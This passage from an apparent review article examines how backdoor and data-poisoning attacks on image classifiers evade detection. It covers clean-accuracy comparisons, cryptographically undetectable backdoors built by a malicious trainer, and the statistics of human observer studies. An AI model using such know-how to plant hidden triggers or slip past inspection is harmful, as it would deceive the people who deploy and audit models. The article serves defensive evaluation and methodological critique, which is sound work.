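On CIFAR-10, BadNets' loss of 0.2 percentage points is well within what chance could produce, but WaNet's loss of 1.3 points is about four standard errors. On CIFAR-100, WaNet's loss of 6.5 points is about ten standard errors. With VGG16, another type of network, WaNet lost 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 (88.9 per cent against 93.5). Whether WaNet keeps accuracy intact, as it claims, therefore depends on the dataset and the network.

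At a poisoning rate of only 0.3 per cent, WaNet scored 66.6 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 79.1 per cent on Imagenette, where it lost 8.6 points, so the number of poisoned images does not explain these losses. The training procedure, which WaNet's attacker controls, is a more likely cause. Nguyen and Tran also warp some training images at random and keep their correct labels, so that the model learns to respond only to the attacker's warp. They did this to 20 per cent of the images in their experiments, twice the share that carried the trigger.

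Nguyen and Tran reported a clean accuracy of 94.15 per cent for WaNet on CIFAR-10 and about 79 per cent on CelebA, a collection of faces. Their results table has no column for an unpoisoned model, so it does not show whether 79 per cent is normal for that task. Tajalli and colleagues' clean model reached 94.7 per cent, about half a point above WaNet's 94.15, but the difference cannot be attributed to poisoning alone because the two groups used different versions of the network and different training settings. To isolate the effect of the poisoning, the clean model must have the same architecture and training schedule as the poisoned one.

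Even a matched baseline has some error, which affects every comparison with it. On Imagenette, 12 of the 19 backdoored models scored higher than the single clean one. So many attacks are unlikely to have improved the model. The clean model may have come out slightly worse than usual, which would make every attack on that dataset look less harmful to accuracy than it was. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), a benchmark paper, reports more broadly that the results of poisoning and backdoor attacks are highly sensitive to the test setup, and that researchers had not compared them in consistent settings.

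Customers usually lack a matched clean model for comparison, since a customer who could train one would have less reason to pay for training. If a contract requires 65 per cent accuracy on a task like CIFAR-100, WaNet's 66.8 is good enough, although the same network could have reached 73.3. Researchers have no fixed standard for "unchanged" accuracy. In one version of the road-sign attack, average clean accuracy fell from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent, which Gu and colleagues called only marginally lower.

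### Failed attacks

Clean accuracy also doesn't show whether a model has a backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 0.3 per cent, BppAttack's model on Imagenette scored 88.3 per cent on clean images, slightly above the clean model, but its ASR was only 1.02 per cent because it had not learned the backdoor. Ordinary mistakes could account for that ASR, since a clean model that misclassifies 12.3 per cent of images, with errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, would assign about 1.4 per cent of images to the attacker's target class.

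A backdoor attack can fail and still leave clean accuracy almost unchanged. In Tajalli and colleagues' main comparison, six of the 76 backdoored models had an attack success rate (ASR) below 5 per cent, and all six were within 0.9 points of the clean model's accuracy. But accuracy is not always normal when an attack fails. On CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch had an accuracy of 93.9 per cent and an ASR of only 30.1 per cent at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent. At a poisoning rate of 0.3 per cent, its accuracy was 94.5 per cent and its ASR was 92.2 per cent.

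Tajalli and colleagues recommend reporting attack success alongside any evidence of stealth, including measurements of a model's internals. The attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy should also come from the same trained model. BppAttack reached an ASR of 73.6 per cent on Imagenette at the higher poisoning rate, and pairing that figure with the clean accuracy from the lower rate would combine results from two different models.

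### Attacks on one chosen test item

Some poisoning attacks use no trigger. The attacker picks one input, such as a photograph, and alters the training data so that the model gives it a chosen wrong label. Xu and colleagues define the goal as changing this one prediction while leaving all others intact, so the attack barely affects average accuracy by design. One more mistake in 10,000 predictions lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, about a twentieth of the standard error. If the customer's test set doesn't include the chosen photograph, an attack that changes only that prediction has no effect on the measured accuracy.

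Success rates also vary widely between individual attacks, which an average doesn't show. Xu and colleagues tested one of these methods on 100 aeroplane pictures from CIFAR-10, targeting each of the nine wrong classes for every picture, with 1 per cent of the training data poisoned. They repeated each of the 900 attacks eight times. The average success rate was 78.94 per cent, but 58.67 per cent of the attacks succeeded every time and 17.44 per cent succeeded in fewer than 40 per cent of the trials.

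To predict which pictures are easy targets, the researchers trained clean models from 100 random starting points for 40 epochs (passes through the data) and recorded how often each picture received its correct label:

EPA = (1/*MN*) Σₘ Σₙ 1{*f*ₘₙ(*x*) = *y*}.

EPA stands for ergodic prediction accuracy. Here *M* is the number of starting points, *N* the number of epochs, *f*ₘₙ the model from start *m* after epoch *n*, and *y* the true label of picture *x*. The term in braces is 1 when the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. For aeroplanes, the attack succeeded 93.83 per cent of the time on the 50 pictures with the lowest EPA and 47.28 per cent on the 50 with the highest. EPA did not consistently predict success on Tiny-ImageNet, which the researchers attribute to the small number of training images per class.

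The easiest targets are thus often pictures that clean models get wrong anyway. Clean models labelled one picture of a car correctly less than 3 per cent of the time (an EPA of 0.0275), and attacks on it succeeded in 98.61 per cent of trials. Even a tester who examined that picture would have little reason to suspect poisoning. Xu and colleagues suggest that defenders identify the most vulnerable items in advance and give them extra protection, for example by inspecting them manually or checking whether several models agree on them.

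### A formal limit on testing

A larger clean test set would make the accuracy estimate more precise, but it could still miss a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for one kind of attacker. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank checks the classifier's accuracy on past cases and finds nothing wrong. But the company has planted a backdoor and secretly sells advice on how to change a few minor details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model always approves it. Applications with exactly the right details practically never occur by chance, so the bank's checks miss the backdoor.

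The formal definition compares a model *h* from honest training with a model *h̃* from the malicious trainer, who also holds a secret key. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test *T*,

|Pr[*T*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*T*(*h̃*) = 1]| ≤ *n*^(−ω(1)).

The number *n* is a security parameter, comparable to the length of a cryptographic key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The right-hand side shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of *n*, so no efficient test can do noticeably better than guessing.

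Goldwasser and colleagues define three versions of this standard, depending on what the tester can examine. In the strongest, the tester has the complete model, including its weights. In the next, the tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs. The weakest version covers testers who learn only averages over the data, and requires

|E[*q*(*h*(*X*), *Y*)] − E[*q*(*h̃*(*X*), *Y*)]| ≤ ε

for every statistic *q* in a given set, where *X* is an input and *Y* its true label. If *q* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the condition means that the two models' accuracies differ by at most ε. A paper that reports unchanged clean accuracy has therefore tested the weakest version of the standard, for a single statistic.

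The first main theorem concerns testers who can only submit inputs. It makes the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If they do, a malicious trainer can add an undetectable backdoor to the result of any training procedure. The modified model checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest. If it is, the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it gives the original model's answer. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature, so no efficient tester can find an input on which the two models differ.

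A simpler version replaces the signature with a random checksum of *n* bits, which a given input satisfies with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With 40 bits, the chance that any of 10,000 test images sets off the backdoor is about one in 100 million.

The second theorem covers testers who have the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and training adjusts only the output layer. The malicious trainer follows the normal procedure but secretly replaces the random weights. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can detect the change. Training adjusts every layer of an ordinary network, and Goldwasser and colleagues call this result a proof of concept.

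Both theorems are about a malicious trainer, who can rewrite the model or choose its random numbers, while a data poisoner can do neither. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not meet their strongest standard, because existing defences can find statistical traces of them inside the model.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit on poisoners whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the training labels. If training on those labels can teach the model to recognise triggers, it can also teach a defender's model to do so. The defender needs the original model's weights and as many labelled examples, with and without the trigger, as the attacker used. Poisoners therefore lack the protection that the theorems give a malicious trainer. Their backdoors can still pass an accuracy test on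 clean images, because the tester has no triggered examples. The proof also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule rather than noticing that a backdoor exists.

### What a drop in accuracy means

Tajalli and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how well an accuracy test detects backdoored models. A tester who had the study's clean models and rejected any model that scored more than one point lower would have accepted 63 of the 76 backdoored models. Of the 13 rejected models, seven would have been WaNet's and the other six would have come from Adap-Patch, Adap-Blend and DFBA.

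Suppose also that the test accepts 98 per cent of clean models, and that the tester initially puts the chance of a backdoor at 10 per cent. If the model passes, the chance falls only to 8.6 per cent. If it fails, the chance rises to 49 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, because the 76 models are not a representative sample of real attacks. The imbalance remains, however, as long as most backdoored models pass and few clean ones fail. Normal accuracy is therefore only weak evidence that a model is clean. A drop in accuracy is stronger evidence of a backdoor, although poor training settings or accidental labelling errors can also cause one.

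Attacks meant to lower accuracy need a different test of stealth, because a fall in clean accuracy is their measure of success. Their stealth depends on whether an inspector finds the altered data before training and whether the victim later traces the poor performance back to it. An attacker who settles for a small drop in accuracy may avoid an investigation, since chance can produce a difference of at least 0.3 points between two clean models on CIFAR-10.

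## Observer tests run by the authors of attacks

Researchers can compute PSNR and clean accuracy without anyone looking at the images, so some who propose an attack also ask people to pick out the altered images. Nguyen and Tran's test for WaNet became a model for later papers.

### The WaNet test

Nguyen and Tran drew 25 images at random from GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. For each of five attacks, they made an altered version of every image and mixed the altered versions with the originals. Forty people then judged whether each of the 50 images was genuine, which gave 2,000 answers per attack. The participants had learned beforehand how the attack works and what its traces look like.

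Nguyen and Tran report fooling rates, the share of answers that are wrong. For WaNet, the rate was 38.6 per cent on altered images, 17.4 per cent on clean ones and 28.0 per cent overall. None of the four earlier attacks exceeded 7.7 per cent overall. They describe 38.6 per cent as "not far away" from the 50 per cent of random selection, and conclude that even trained people find WaNet hard to detect.

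But guessing produces a 50 per cent miss rate only if people flag half of all the images, including half of the clean ones. WaNet's observers flagged just 17.4 per cent of the clean images. Someone who flagged images at random at that rate would catch 17.4 per cent of the altered ones and miss 82.6 per cent. The observers caught 61.4 per cent, so they were clearly not guessing.

### Sensitivity and caution

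Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse this kind of task, separates an observer's ability to distinguish clean and altered images from their readiness to flag an image as altered. It assumes that clean and altered images both vary in how odd they look to the observer, but that altered ones look odder on average. The observer flags any image whose oddness passes a personal threshold. An observer with a higher threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more altered images.

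Suppose that the impressions from clean and from altered images follow two bell curves of the same width. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity:

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the detection rate, *F* is the false alarm rate, and *z* converts a proportion to a position on the standard bell curve. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. People who cannot tell the images apart flag both kinds equally often, so their d′ is 0 whatever their threshold. For WaNet, *z*(0.614) is 0.29 and *z*(0.174) is −0.94, so d′ is 0.29 − (−0.94) = 1.23.

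The other four attacks in the test were a patch, Blend, SIG (which adds faint stripes) and ReFool (which adds a fake reflection). The detection rates and d′ below follow from the published fooling rates.

| Attack | Altered images flagged (%) | Clean images flagged (%) | Overall fooling rate (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 91.3 | 6.1 | 7.4 | 2.9 |
| Blend | 98.6 | 10.1 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| SIG | 97.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
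| ReFool | 97.7 | 13.1 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| WaNet | 61.4 | 17.4 | 28.0 | 1.2 |

WaNet was much harder to spot than the others, but people could still tell its images from clean ones. An observer with a d′ of 1.23 and a neutral threshold would answer correctly 73 per cent of the time.

The clean images were the same 25 signs in every set, yet the false alarm rate ranged from 2.6 to 17.4 per cent. People can wait until they see the mark if an attack leaves an obvious one, but when the mark is faint, ordinary irregularities start to look suspicious. Nguyen and Tran similarly say that better attacks cause more mistakes on clean images too.

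A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false alarm rate. Observers caught slightly more of Blend's images than of SIG's, but they also flagged about four times as many clean images in the Blend test, so SIG has the higher d′. The detection rate for a single attack can also change with the observer's threshold for flagging an image. At WaNet's d′ of 1.23, people who flag 5 per cent of clean images would miss 66 per cent of the poisoned ones, while people who flag 40 per cent of clean images would miss only 16 per cent.

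If all the answers were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for WaNet's d′ would be about 1.11 to 1.35. They are not, because each person answered many times and all 40 judged the same images. Some images were also easier than others. The ones people caught most often included a round sign that was no longer quite round and a sign with a slightly curved edge. But even if the 1,000 answers on altered images counted as only 100 independent answers, and the 1,000 on clean images did too, the interval would be 0.85 to 1.61, still far from 0.

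Pooling the answers of different people tends to lower d′. If two observers each have a d′ of 2 but their thresholds are two standard deviations apart, their pooled d′ is about 1.3. The typical participant may therefore have been better at spotting WaNet than the pooled d′ of 1.23 indicates.

### Chance levels in different designs

Other researchers have used different tasks, which changes the fooling rate that guessing produces. The table compares three task designs for observers who cannot see the alteration at all (d′ = 0) and for observers as sensitive as WaNet's.

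| Task | Fooling rate at d′ = 0 | Fooling rate at d′ = 1.23 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge single images, half of them altered | 50% | 27% |
| Pick the altered image from a pair | 50% | 19% |
| Pick the altered image from five | 80% | 43% |

The first row assumes a neutral threshold, which gives an error rate of 1 − Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. In the other two tasks the observer picks the image that looks oddest, so no threshold is involved. The error rate for a pair is 1 − Φ(d′/√2). With five images, the altered one has to look odder than all four clean ones, and the error rate is

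1 − ∫ φ(*t* − d′) Φ(*t*)⁴ d*t*,

where φ is the bell curve itself. The same eyes looking at the same alteration could thus produce a fooling rate of 19, 27 or 43 per cent, depending on the task.

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that poisons the artificial images some developers generate to enlarge a small training set. For each of three datasets, 20 people looked at 200 groups of five images and tried to find the one poisoned image in each. The fooling rates were 80.78 per cent for a subset of CIFAR-10, 80.43 per cent for ImageNet photographs and 79.45 per cent for pictures of cars.

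The paper says that its test follows WaNet's protocol, but a rate of 80 per cent in this test corresponds to 50 per cent in WaNet's. Comparing the paper's result directly with WaNet's overall rate of 28 per cent would exaggerate the difference between the attacks, since WaNet might reach about 43 per cent with groups of five.

Xiang and colleagues call their result statistically indistinguishable from guessing. They report no test or interval, but their figures support the claim. The three rates fit a total of 4,000 answers per dataset, as if all 20 people judged all 200 groups. Guessing would then give 80 per cent with a standard error of

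√(0.8 × 0.2 / 4,000) = 0.63 percentage points,

and all three rates are within 1.3 standard errors of 80. Even if the 20 answers on each group counted as a single answer, d′ would probably be no higher than about 0.25.

However, the test has no results for an attack that people should be able to spot. Participants who clicked at random would also have produced a fooling rate of 80 per cent. If the same 20 people judged all three datasets, each looked at 3,000 images, and some may well have stopped trying. Xiang and colleagues also note that image generators leave their own artefacts, which make triggers harder to identify. The result may therefore not apply to poisoned photographs.

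### Similarity ratings and pairs

*MEGATRON* (Gong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) reports two tests of a clean-label attack on vision transformers, image classifiers that divide a picture into patches. The researchers recruited 50 volunteers, students and staff aged 20 to 30, explained the attack to them, and used 80 poisoned images from four datasets.

In the first test, each volunteer saw a clean image on the left and its poisoned version on the right, and rated their similarity from 1 ("very different") to 5 ("look exactly the same"). More than half of the poisoned images averaged above 4.9. An average of exactly 4.9 could mean that 45 of the 50 volunteers saw no difference and five saw a slight one. Every pair contained a poisoned image, so the test did not measure how the same volunteers would rate two identical images. If some of them never give a 5, an average of 4.9 may be as high as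 any pair can get, but if identical pairs always score 5, an average of 4.9 means that a few people noticed a difference.

The second test showed the same kind of pair in random order and asked the volunteers to choose the malicious image. About half of the images had an identification rate below 48 per cent, which Gong and colleagues compare to random guessing. This design is good because volunteers must choose an image from every pair, so their caution about calling an image malicious cannot affect the result. But the figure gives little information about the other half of the images. It would be the same if people had identified those images 80 per cent of the time.

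The full distribution of identification rates would be more informative. If 50 people guess, the rate for a single image has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so only one or two of the 80 images should reach 66 per cent. If more did, that would show that some of the images are visibly altered, and a few of those may be enough to make an inspector suspicious of a dataset. Rates far below 50 per cent would also suggest a visible difference, with people mistaking the clean image for the altered one.

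Gong and colleagues also cite their user study as evidence that people can hardly see the trigger when its strongest part is at 50 per cent opacity and the rest at 10 per cent. But they describe the images in both tests as poisoned training images, which the attack keeps close to ordinary pictures of the target class. An onlooker would see the trigger itself on the input.

### Five observers and eight attacks

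Zhang and colleagues cite the WaNet test as the basis for their own, which compares INACTIVE, their attack on models that learn from unlabelled images, with seven other attacks. For each attack, five people sorted 100 images into clean and altered. The images were 50 ImageNet photographs and an altered version of each.

INACTIVE's fooling rate, the share of images that five observers misjudged, was 50.6 per cent on altered images and 48.4 per cent on clean ones. This gives a d′ of about 0.03, close to the zero expected from guessing. The same observers caught 97.6 per cent of the images from SSLBKD, an attack with a visible patch, with a false alarm rate of 7.4 per cent and a d′ of 3.4. They were therefore paying attention for at least part of the test, which makes the result for INACTIVE more convincing.

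For two stealthier competing attacks, CTRL and ISSBA, d′ was 1.1 and 1.3 respectively. ISSBA's overall fooling rate of 25.6 per cent is close to WaNet's 28.0 per cent, but this does not show that the two are equally visible, because ISSBA's rate comes from five people looking at photographs and WaNet's from 40 people looking at road signs. Even d′, which corrects for the observers' caution, depends on the images and the observers.

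The test is also small. INACTIVE's d′ comes from 250 answers on altered images and 250 on clean ones, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.25 if the answers are independent. The number of people matters more than the number of answers. If one person in five could spot the trigger, about a third of random groups of five would include nobody who could (0.8⁵ = 0.33).

Two of the published rates, 50.6 and 7.4 per cent, also don't fit the design. With 250 answers, every rate must be a multiple of 0.4 per cent, so these two are impossible unless some answers are missing. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion.

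Zhang and colleagues say they briefed participants on backdoor triggers and the seven rival attacks, but not whether the briefing covered INACTIVE's own trigger, which changes colours. If it did not, participants were probably worse at spotting INACTIVE's images than those of the other attacks. The researchers also reviewed unusual answers and questioned participants further to check that they had understood the task, which can bias the result unless "unusual" is defined in advance. They acknowledge that people can still detect subtle traces in INACTIVE's images, such as slight colour changes.

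### An F1 score that rewards suspicion

In *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested people on lists of attributes instead of images. Their attack, CAT, targets models that first describe a picture by attributes, such as "wing color: white", and then classify it from the description alone. CAT changes some attributes in the training data and, in the paper's main version, also gives the altered examples a wrong label. Three evaluators tried to find the altered lists in a set of 60, knowing that there were 30.

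The paper reports an F1 score for each evaluator. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that are really altered) with recall (the detection rate):

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of altered lists that the evaluator flagged, *FP* the number of clean lists flagged, and *FN* the number of altered lists missed. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall. The table also includes GPT-4 Vision, an older OpenAI model that Lai and colleagues ran three times on the same task.

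| Who judged | Altered lists flagged (of 30) | Clean lists flagged (of 30) | Correct answers (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 30 | 29 | 51.7 | 0.674 |
| Evaluator 2 | 8 | 9 | 48.3 | 0.340 |
| Evaluator 3 | 1 | 2 | 48.3 | 0.061 |
| GPT-4 Vision, best run | 29 | 30 | 48.3 | 0.652 |
| Anyone who flags everything | 30 | 30 | 50.0 | 0.667 |

None of the evaluators could tell the altered lists from the clean ones, but the first evaluator's F1 score was eleven times the third's. The first flagged 59 of the 60 lists, and the third flagged three. F1 does not count the clean lists that an evaluator correctly leaves alone, so when half of the items are altered, evaluators who flag most items score higher. GPT-4 Vision flagged every clean list in all three runs, and its F1 score was still almost twice the second evaluator's.

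Together, the three people flagged 39 of 90 altered lists and 40 of 90 clean ones. This supports the claim that CAT is hard to spot, but the sample is small. Even if all the answers are independent, the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

The evaluators were told not to rely on the pictures or the class labels, which may have made the task harder than a real inspection. An inspector who has the picture can check whether the bird's wings are white, and may notice that the label is wrong. One evaluator reported comparing the attributes with the pictures anyway, and complained that much of the data was mislabelled to begin with. Such errors in the clean data make poisoned examples harder to spot.

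### Images, people and viewing conditions

The five tests differ in size, and only two of them include attacks that people could easily see.

| Test | People | Items judged | Easily visible attacks included |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 40 | 50 images for each of 5 attacks | yes |
| INACTIVE | 5 | 100 images for each of 8 attacks | yes |
| Xiang and colleagues | 20 | 200 groups of five for each of 3 datasets | no |
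| Megatron | 50 | 80 poisoned images, each beside its original | no |
| CAT | 3 | 60 attribute lists | no |

The four image tests and the table of CAT scores have no confidence intervals and no analysis that accounts for repeated answers by the same person. The descriptions of the image tests also don't give the viewing time or the size of the images on the screen, both of which can change the result. The signs in GTSRB range from 32 to 250 pixels across, and Nguyen and Tran shrank them to 32 for the classifier. A bent edge that is clear at 250 pixels may disappear at 32, and people who can zoom in for a minute will find more than people who glance at a thumbnail.

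The choice of images can make a trigger easier or harder to notice. A warp is easier to notice on a traffic sign, which has straight edges and perfect circles, than on a frog or a tree, so WaNet might do better with natural photographs. But Blend's pattern may stand out less on a busy photograph than on the plain surface of a sign. Researchers who test their own attack also choose the strength of the competing triggers, and a fainter overlay would have given Blend a lower d′. This is one reason to have WaNet tested by researchers who have no attack of their own to promote.

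In the WaNet and INACTIVE tests, the same picture appeared both clean and altered within one set. A participant who remembered one version could compare it with the other, which a data inspector without the originals cannot do. In the WaNet test, the same clean signs also appeared in every attack's set, so participants could learn to recognise them. All of the tests made altered items far more common than they would be in most poisoned datasets, which affects how readily people judge an item to be altered.

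### What a sound test needs

A sound test either reports the false alarm rate alongside the detection rate or makes people choose between images, so that their general readiness to flag images does not affect the result. The measures go by different names, which makes the false alarm rate easy to overlook. *SteganoBackdoor* and *SABER*, discussed below, count the poisoned items that people find, while *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), which concerns logos hidden in the training images of an image generator, reports a "rejection rate", the share of images that evaluators flagged. Rejecting 20 per cent of the poisoned images suggests that people can detect some of the poisoning if they reject only 2 per cent of the originals, but not if they reject 20 per cent of those too.

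The test also needs items with a known answer. An obvious trigger shows whether participants are trying, and identical pairs show how often they report a difference where none exists. In *Hide and Seek*, 10 per cent of the pairs shown to observers with access to the originals were identical. A university ethics board also approved the study.

Participants should see only one version of each picture, and seeing one attack should not affect their answers on the next. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) describes a simple way to prevent this by having each expert inspect only one poisoned dataset. If that requires too many people, researchers can vary the order of the attacks from person to person. They should also draw the images at random from more than one dataset, and test triggered inputs separately from poisoned training images if the two look different.

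Viewing time is worth recording because people may find an alteration only after a long search. *SABER* (2024), a study of poisoned computer code, reports both the detection rate and the time participants took, and tests whether the difference in time is statistically significant.

The analysis has to treat both the people and the images as samples. If each person gives *m* answers and any two answers by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

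1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

In the WaNet test, each person judged 25 altered images per attack. If the correlation between one person's answers is only 0.1, the effective number of answers falls by a factor of 3.4, so 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 294 independent ones. Answers by different people about the same image are also correlated, which reduces the number further. A common remedy is to resample people and images at random many times, keeping all the answers for each one together, and to take the confidence interval from the spread of the recalculated results.

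### Failing to beat chance

A small test can easily miss a real difference, so a result close to chance does not prove that an alteration is invisible. Suppose that people can pick the altered image from a pair 60 per cent of the time. In a test with 50 independent answers, they need at least 32 correct to beat chance at the usual 5 per cent level, which they will manage only about one time in three. Otherwise, the researchers could report that observers did no better than guessing. Detecting this ability 80 per cent of the time requires about 155 independent answers, or about 620 if the true rate is 55 per cent.

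Researchers who want to claim invisibility should instead decide in advance how much detection they would regard as negligible, and show that the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. If the limit is 55 per cent correct on pairs and people are only guessing, about 620 independent answers are again needed for an 80 per cent chance of showing this. The test by Xiang and colleagues may be large enough for such a claim, but it lacks visible triggers to check whether people were trying. The INACTIVE test includes visible triggers but has only five observers.

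*SteganoBackdoor* (2025) describes an attack on text in which two of six readers found one poisoned sentence among 99 clean ones. The researchers declined to draw any conclusion from so small a sample, and few other papers are as cautious. Averages over a group can also hide a few very good observers. If 50 people try to pick the poisoned image from each pair, and 45 of them guess while the other five are always right, the group scores 55 per cent. Yet any one of those five, working as a company's inspector, would catch every poisoned image.

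## Independent observer studies, and whether image scores predict what people notice

*Hide and Seek* tested 20 published attacks invented by other researchers on six image collections: CIFAR-10, German road signs, ImageNet photographs and three sets of digits. Ten of the attacks plant backdoors, and the other ten produce adversarial images, which are inputs with small changes that make an unpoisoned model misclassify them. Some attacks had more than one variant, so there were 23 to compare.

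The researchers computed 24 image scores for each attack, using 1,000 altered images per dataset. They then sent questionnaires to computer science students at three institutions and received 1,526 responses containing 30,369 judgements. They chose these students because they resemble the system administrators and AI users who might have to check a dataset.

### Looking with and without the original

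Each questionnaire had 20 items. Some people compared each image with its original, some judged single images after seeing three clean references, and the rest judged single images without references.

| | Original alongside | Clean references | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 504 | 512 | 510 |
| Mean detection rate (%) | 75.9 | 62.2 | 67.9 |
| False alarm rate (%) | 5.2 | 12.5 | 23.7 |

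People caught most of the altered images in all three conditions. They took a median of 91 seconds for 20 pairs and 66 seconds for 20 single images with references, or between three and five seconds per item. An inspector who took longer might catch more.

The averages hide large differences between types of attack. The table gives detection rates in per cent.

| Attack | Original alongside | Clean references | No references |
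|---|---|---|---|
| Patch backdoors (average) | 92.7 | 89.0 | about 90 |
| Noise-based backdoors | 70–80 | 70–80 | 70–80 |
| Changes to the whole image (average) | 72.9 | about 50 | 53.7 |
| Instagram filter | 98.6 | 33–39 | 33–39 |
| WaNet | 28.5 | 17.8 | 32.6 |

Patches were easy to spot whether or not people had the original. Noise-based backdoors, including Hidden Trigger, were also easy to see. Adversarial images made with similar noise were harder to spot, with average detection rates between 49 and 62 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference to backdoors needing stronger noise, because the model has to learn the pattern as a prominent feature.

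The Instagram filter recolours the whole picture, as photo apps do. The change is obvious next to the original, but a recoloured photograph on its own looks like many others. Some of the people who flagged it may have been guessing, since they also flagged 12 to 24 per cent of clean images.

WaNet was the hardest backdoor to spot in the independent study. With clean references, people flagged 17.8 per cent of its images and 12.5 per cent of clean ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.2. In a test by Nguyen and Tran, who created WaNet, d′ was 1.2, probably because they briefed participants on the warp and used road signs, which made it easier to spot. In the independent study, d′ was also higher, at about 1.1, when people saw the original alongside.

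These rates concern only the look of the images, not the wrong labels that could also give away a dirty-label attack such as WaNet.

### Image size and background

How easily people noticed an attack could depend on the dataset. Small patches such as BadNets' were less noticeable on ImageNet photographs than on small images, probably largely because of how the questionnaire displayed them. The researchers enlarged the small images to four times their width and shrank the photographs to 200 pixels across, so a 4×4 patch was 16 pixels wide on a CIFAR-10 image and less than 4 pixels wide on a photograph.

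WaNet and Blend were also harder to spot on the larger images, and noise was harder to see in detailed photographs. Most attacks stood out on SYNDIGIT, a set of computer-generated digits with plain backgrounds.

The image scores showed almost none of this. Scores across attacks followed such a similar pattern in all six datasets that the researchers concluded the dataset was not a significant factor. Scores reported on one dataset therefore give little idea of how visible the trigger would be on another.

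The share of clean images that people wrongly flagged also differed between datasets. On MNIST-M, which combines handwritten digits with patches of photographs, it was 30.3 per cent for people with references and 48.8 per cent for people without them. On ImageNet, it stayed below 5.5 per cent in every condition. Most people already know what an ordinary photograph looks like, so three more examples add little.

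### Do people detect more without references?

The detection rate was almost six points higher among people without references than among people who had them, although the researchers had expected those without references to do worst. *Hide and Seek* concludes that this refutes the claim in earlier papers that adversarial images are likely to escape novices who do not know the dataset. People without references also became more aggressive and raised more false alarms.

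Counting false alarms changes the conclusion, because people without references flagged more of both the altered and clean images but were worse at telling them apart. From the pooled rates, d′ is roughly 2.3 with the original alongside, 1.5 with clean references and 1.2 without references. If people with references had also flagged 23.7 per cent of clean images, a d′ of 1.5 implies that they would have caught about 77 per cent of the altered ones instead of 62 per cent.

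In practice, the extra detections would come with many more false alarms. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 images contains 100 poisoned ones. At the study's average rates, an inspector with references would flag 62 of the poisoned images and about 1,230 clean ones. An inspector without references would flag 68 poisoned images and about 2,350 clean ones, which is six more detections and about 1,100 more false alarms.

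These d′ values are approximate because they pool many attacks, datasets and people. The value for pairs is the roughest, since deciding whether two images match is a different task from judging one image. The other two conditions used the same question, so comparing them is fairer. If a tenth of the images were clean, as in the questionnaire with pairs, the gap between 1.5 and 1.2 would be about four standard errors, assuming independent answers. That assumption is less of a problem here than in the WaNet test, because each person judged only 20 items.

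### Crowd workers

The researchers had first tried to recruit people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small tasks for pay. They paid $0.50 for each of 200 questionnaires and accepted only workers whose previous jobs had an approval rate above 95 per cent. Every questionnaire included two pairs of identical images and two pairs of completely different ones. Workers called about half of each kind different, as they would have if they were clicking at random, so the researchers abandoned the trial. Without those control pairs, the researchers could have mistaken the workers' answers for evidence that people cannot see the attacks.

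Other researchers have had better results from the same website. For *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) collected about 14,000 judgements there on 2,800 pairs of images. Workers saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then the other image for a second, and chose "same" or "different". They called only 4.1 per cent of identical pairs different, so crowd workers can evidently do this kind of task.

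### How well scores predict detection

*Hide and Seek* uses Spearman's rank correlation to compare the ranking of attacks by each image score with their ranking by detection rate. The correlation runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. PSNR, SSIM and FSIM should correlate negatively with detection rate, because a higher score means a more similar image. The last column covers only noise-based attacks.

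| Score | Original alongside | Clean references | No references | Noise only, clean references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | −0.82 | −0.59 | −0.48 | −0.80 |
| SSIM | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.50 | −0.77 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Spectral angle | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| FSIM | −0.27 | −0.03 | −0.10 | −0.78 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

PSNR, which is calculated by comparing an image with its original, predicts detection well when people can also see the original. When they can't, the correlation is −0.48, so PSNR accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the attacks' detection ranks. LPIPS does slightly better, but the difference is too small to rank the two scores, because with only 23 attacks as data points, a correlation of 0.64 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

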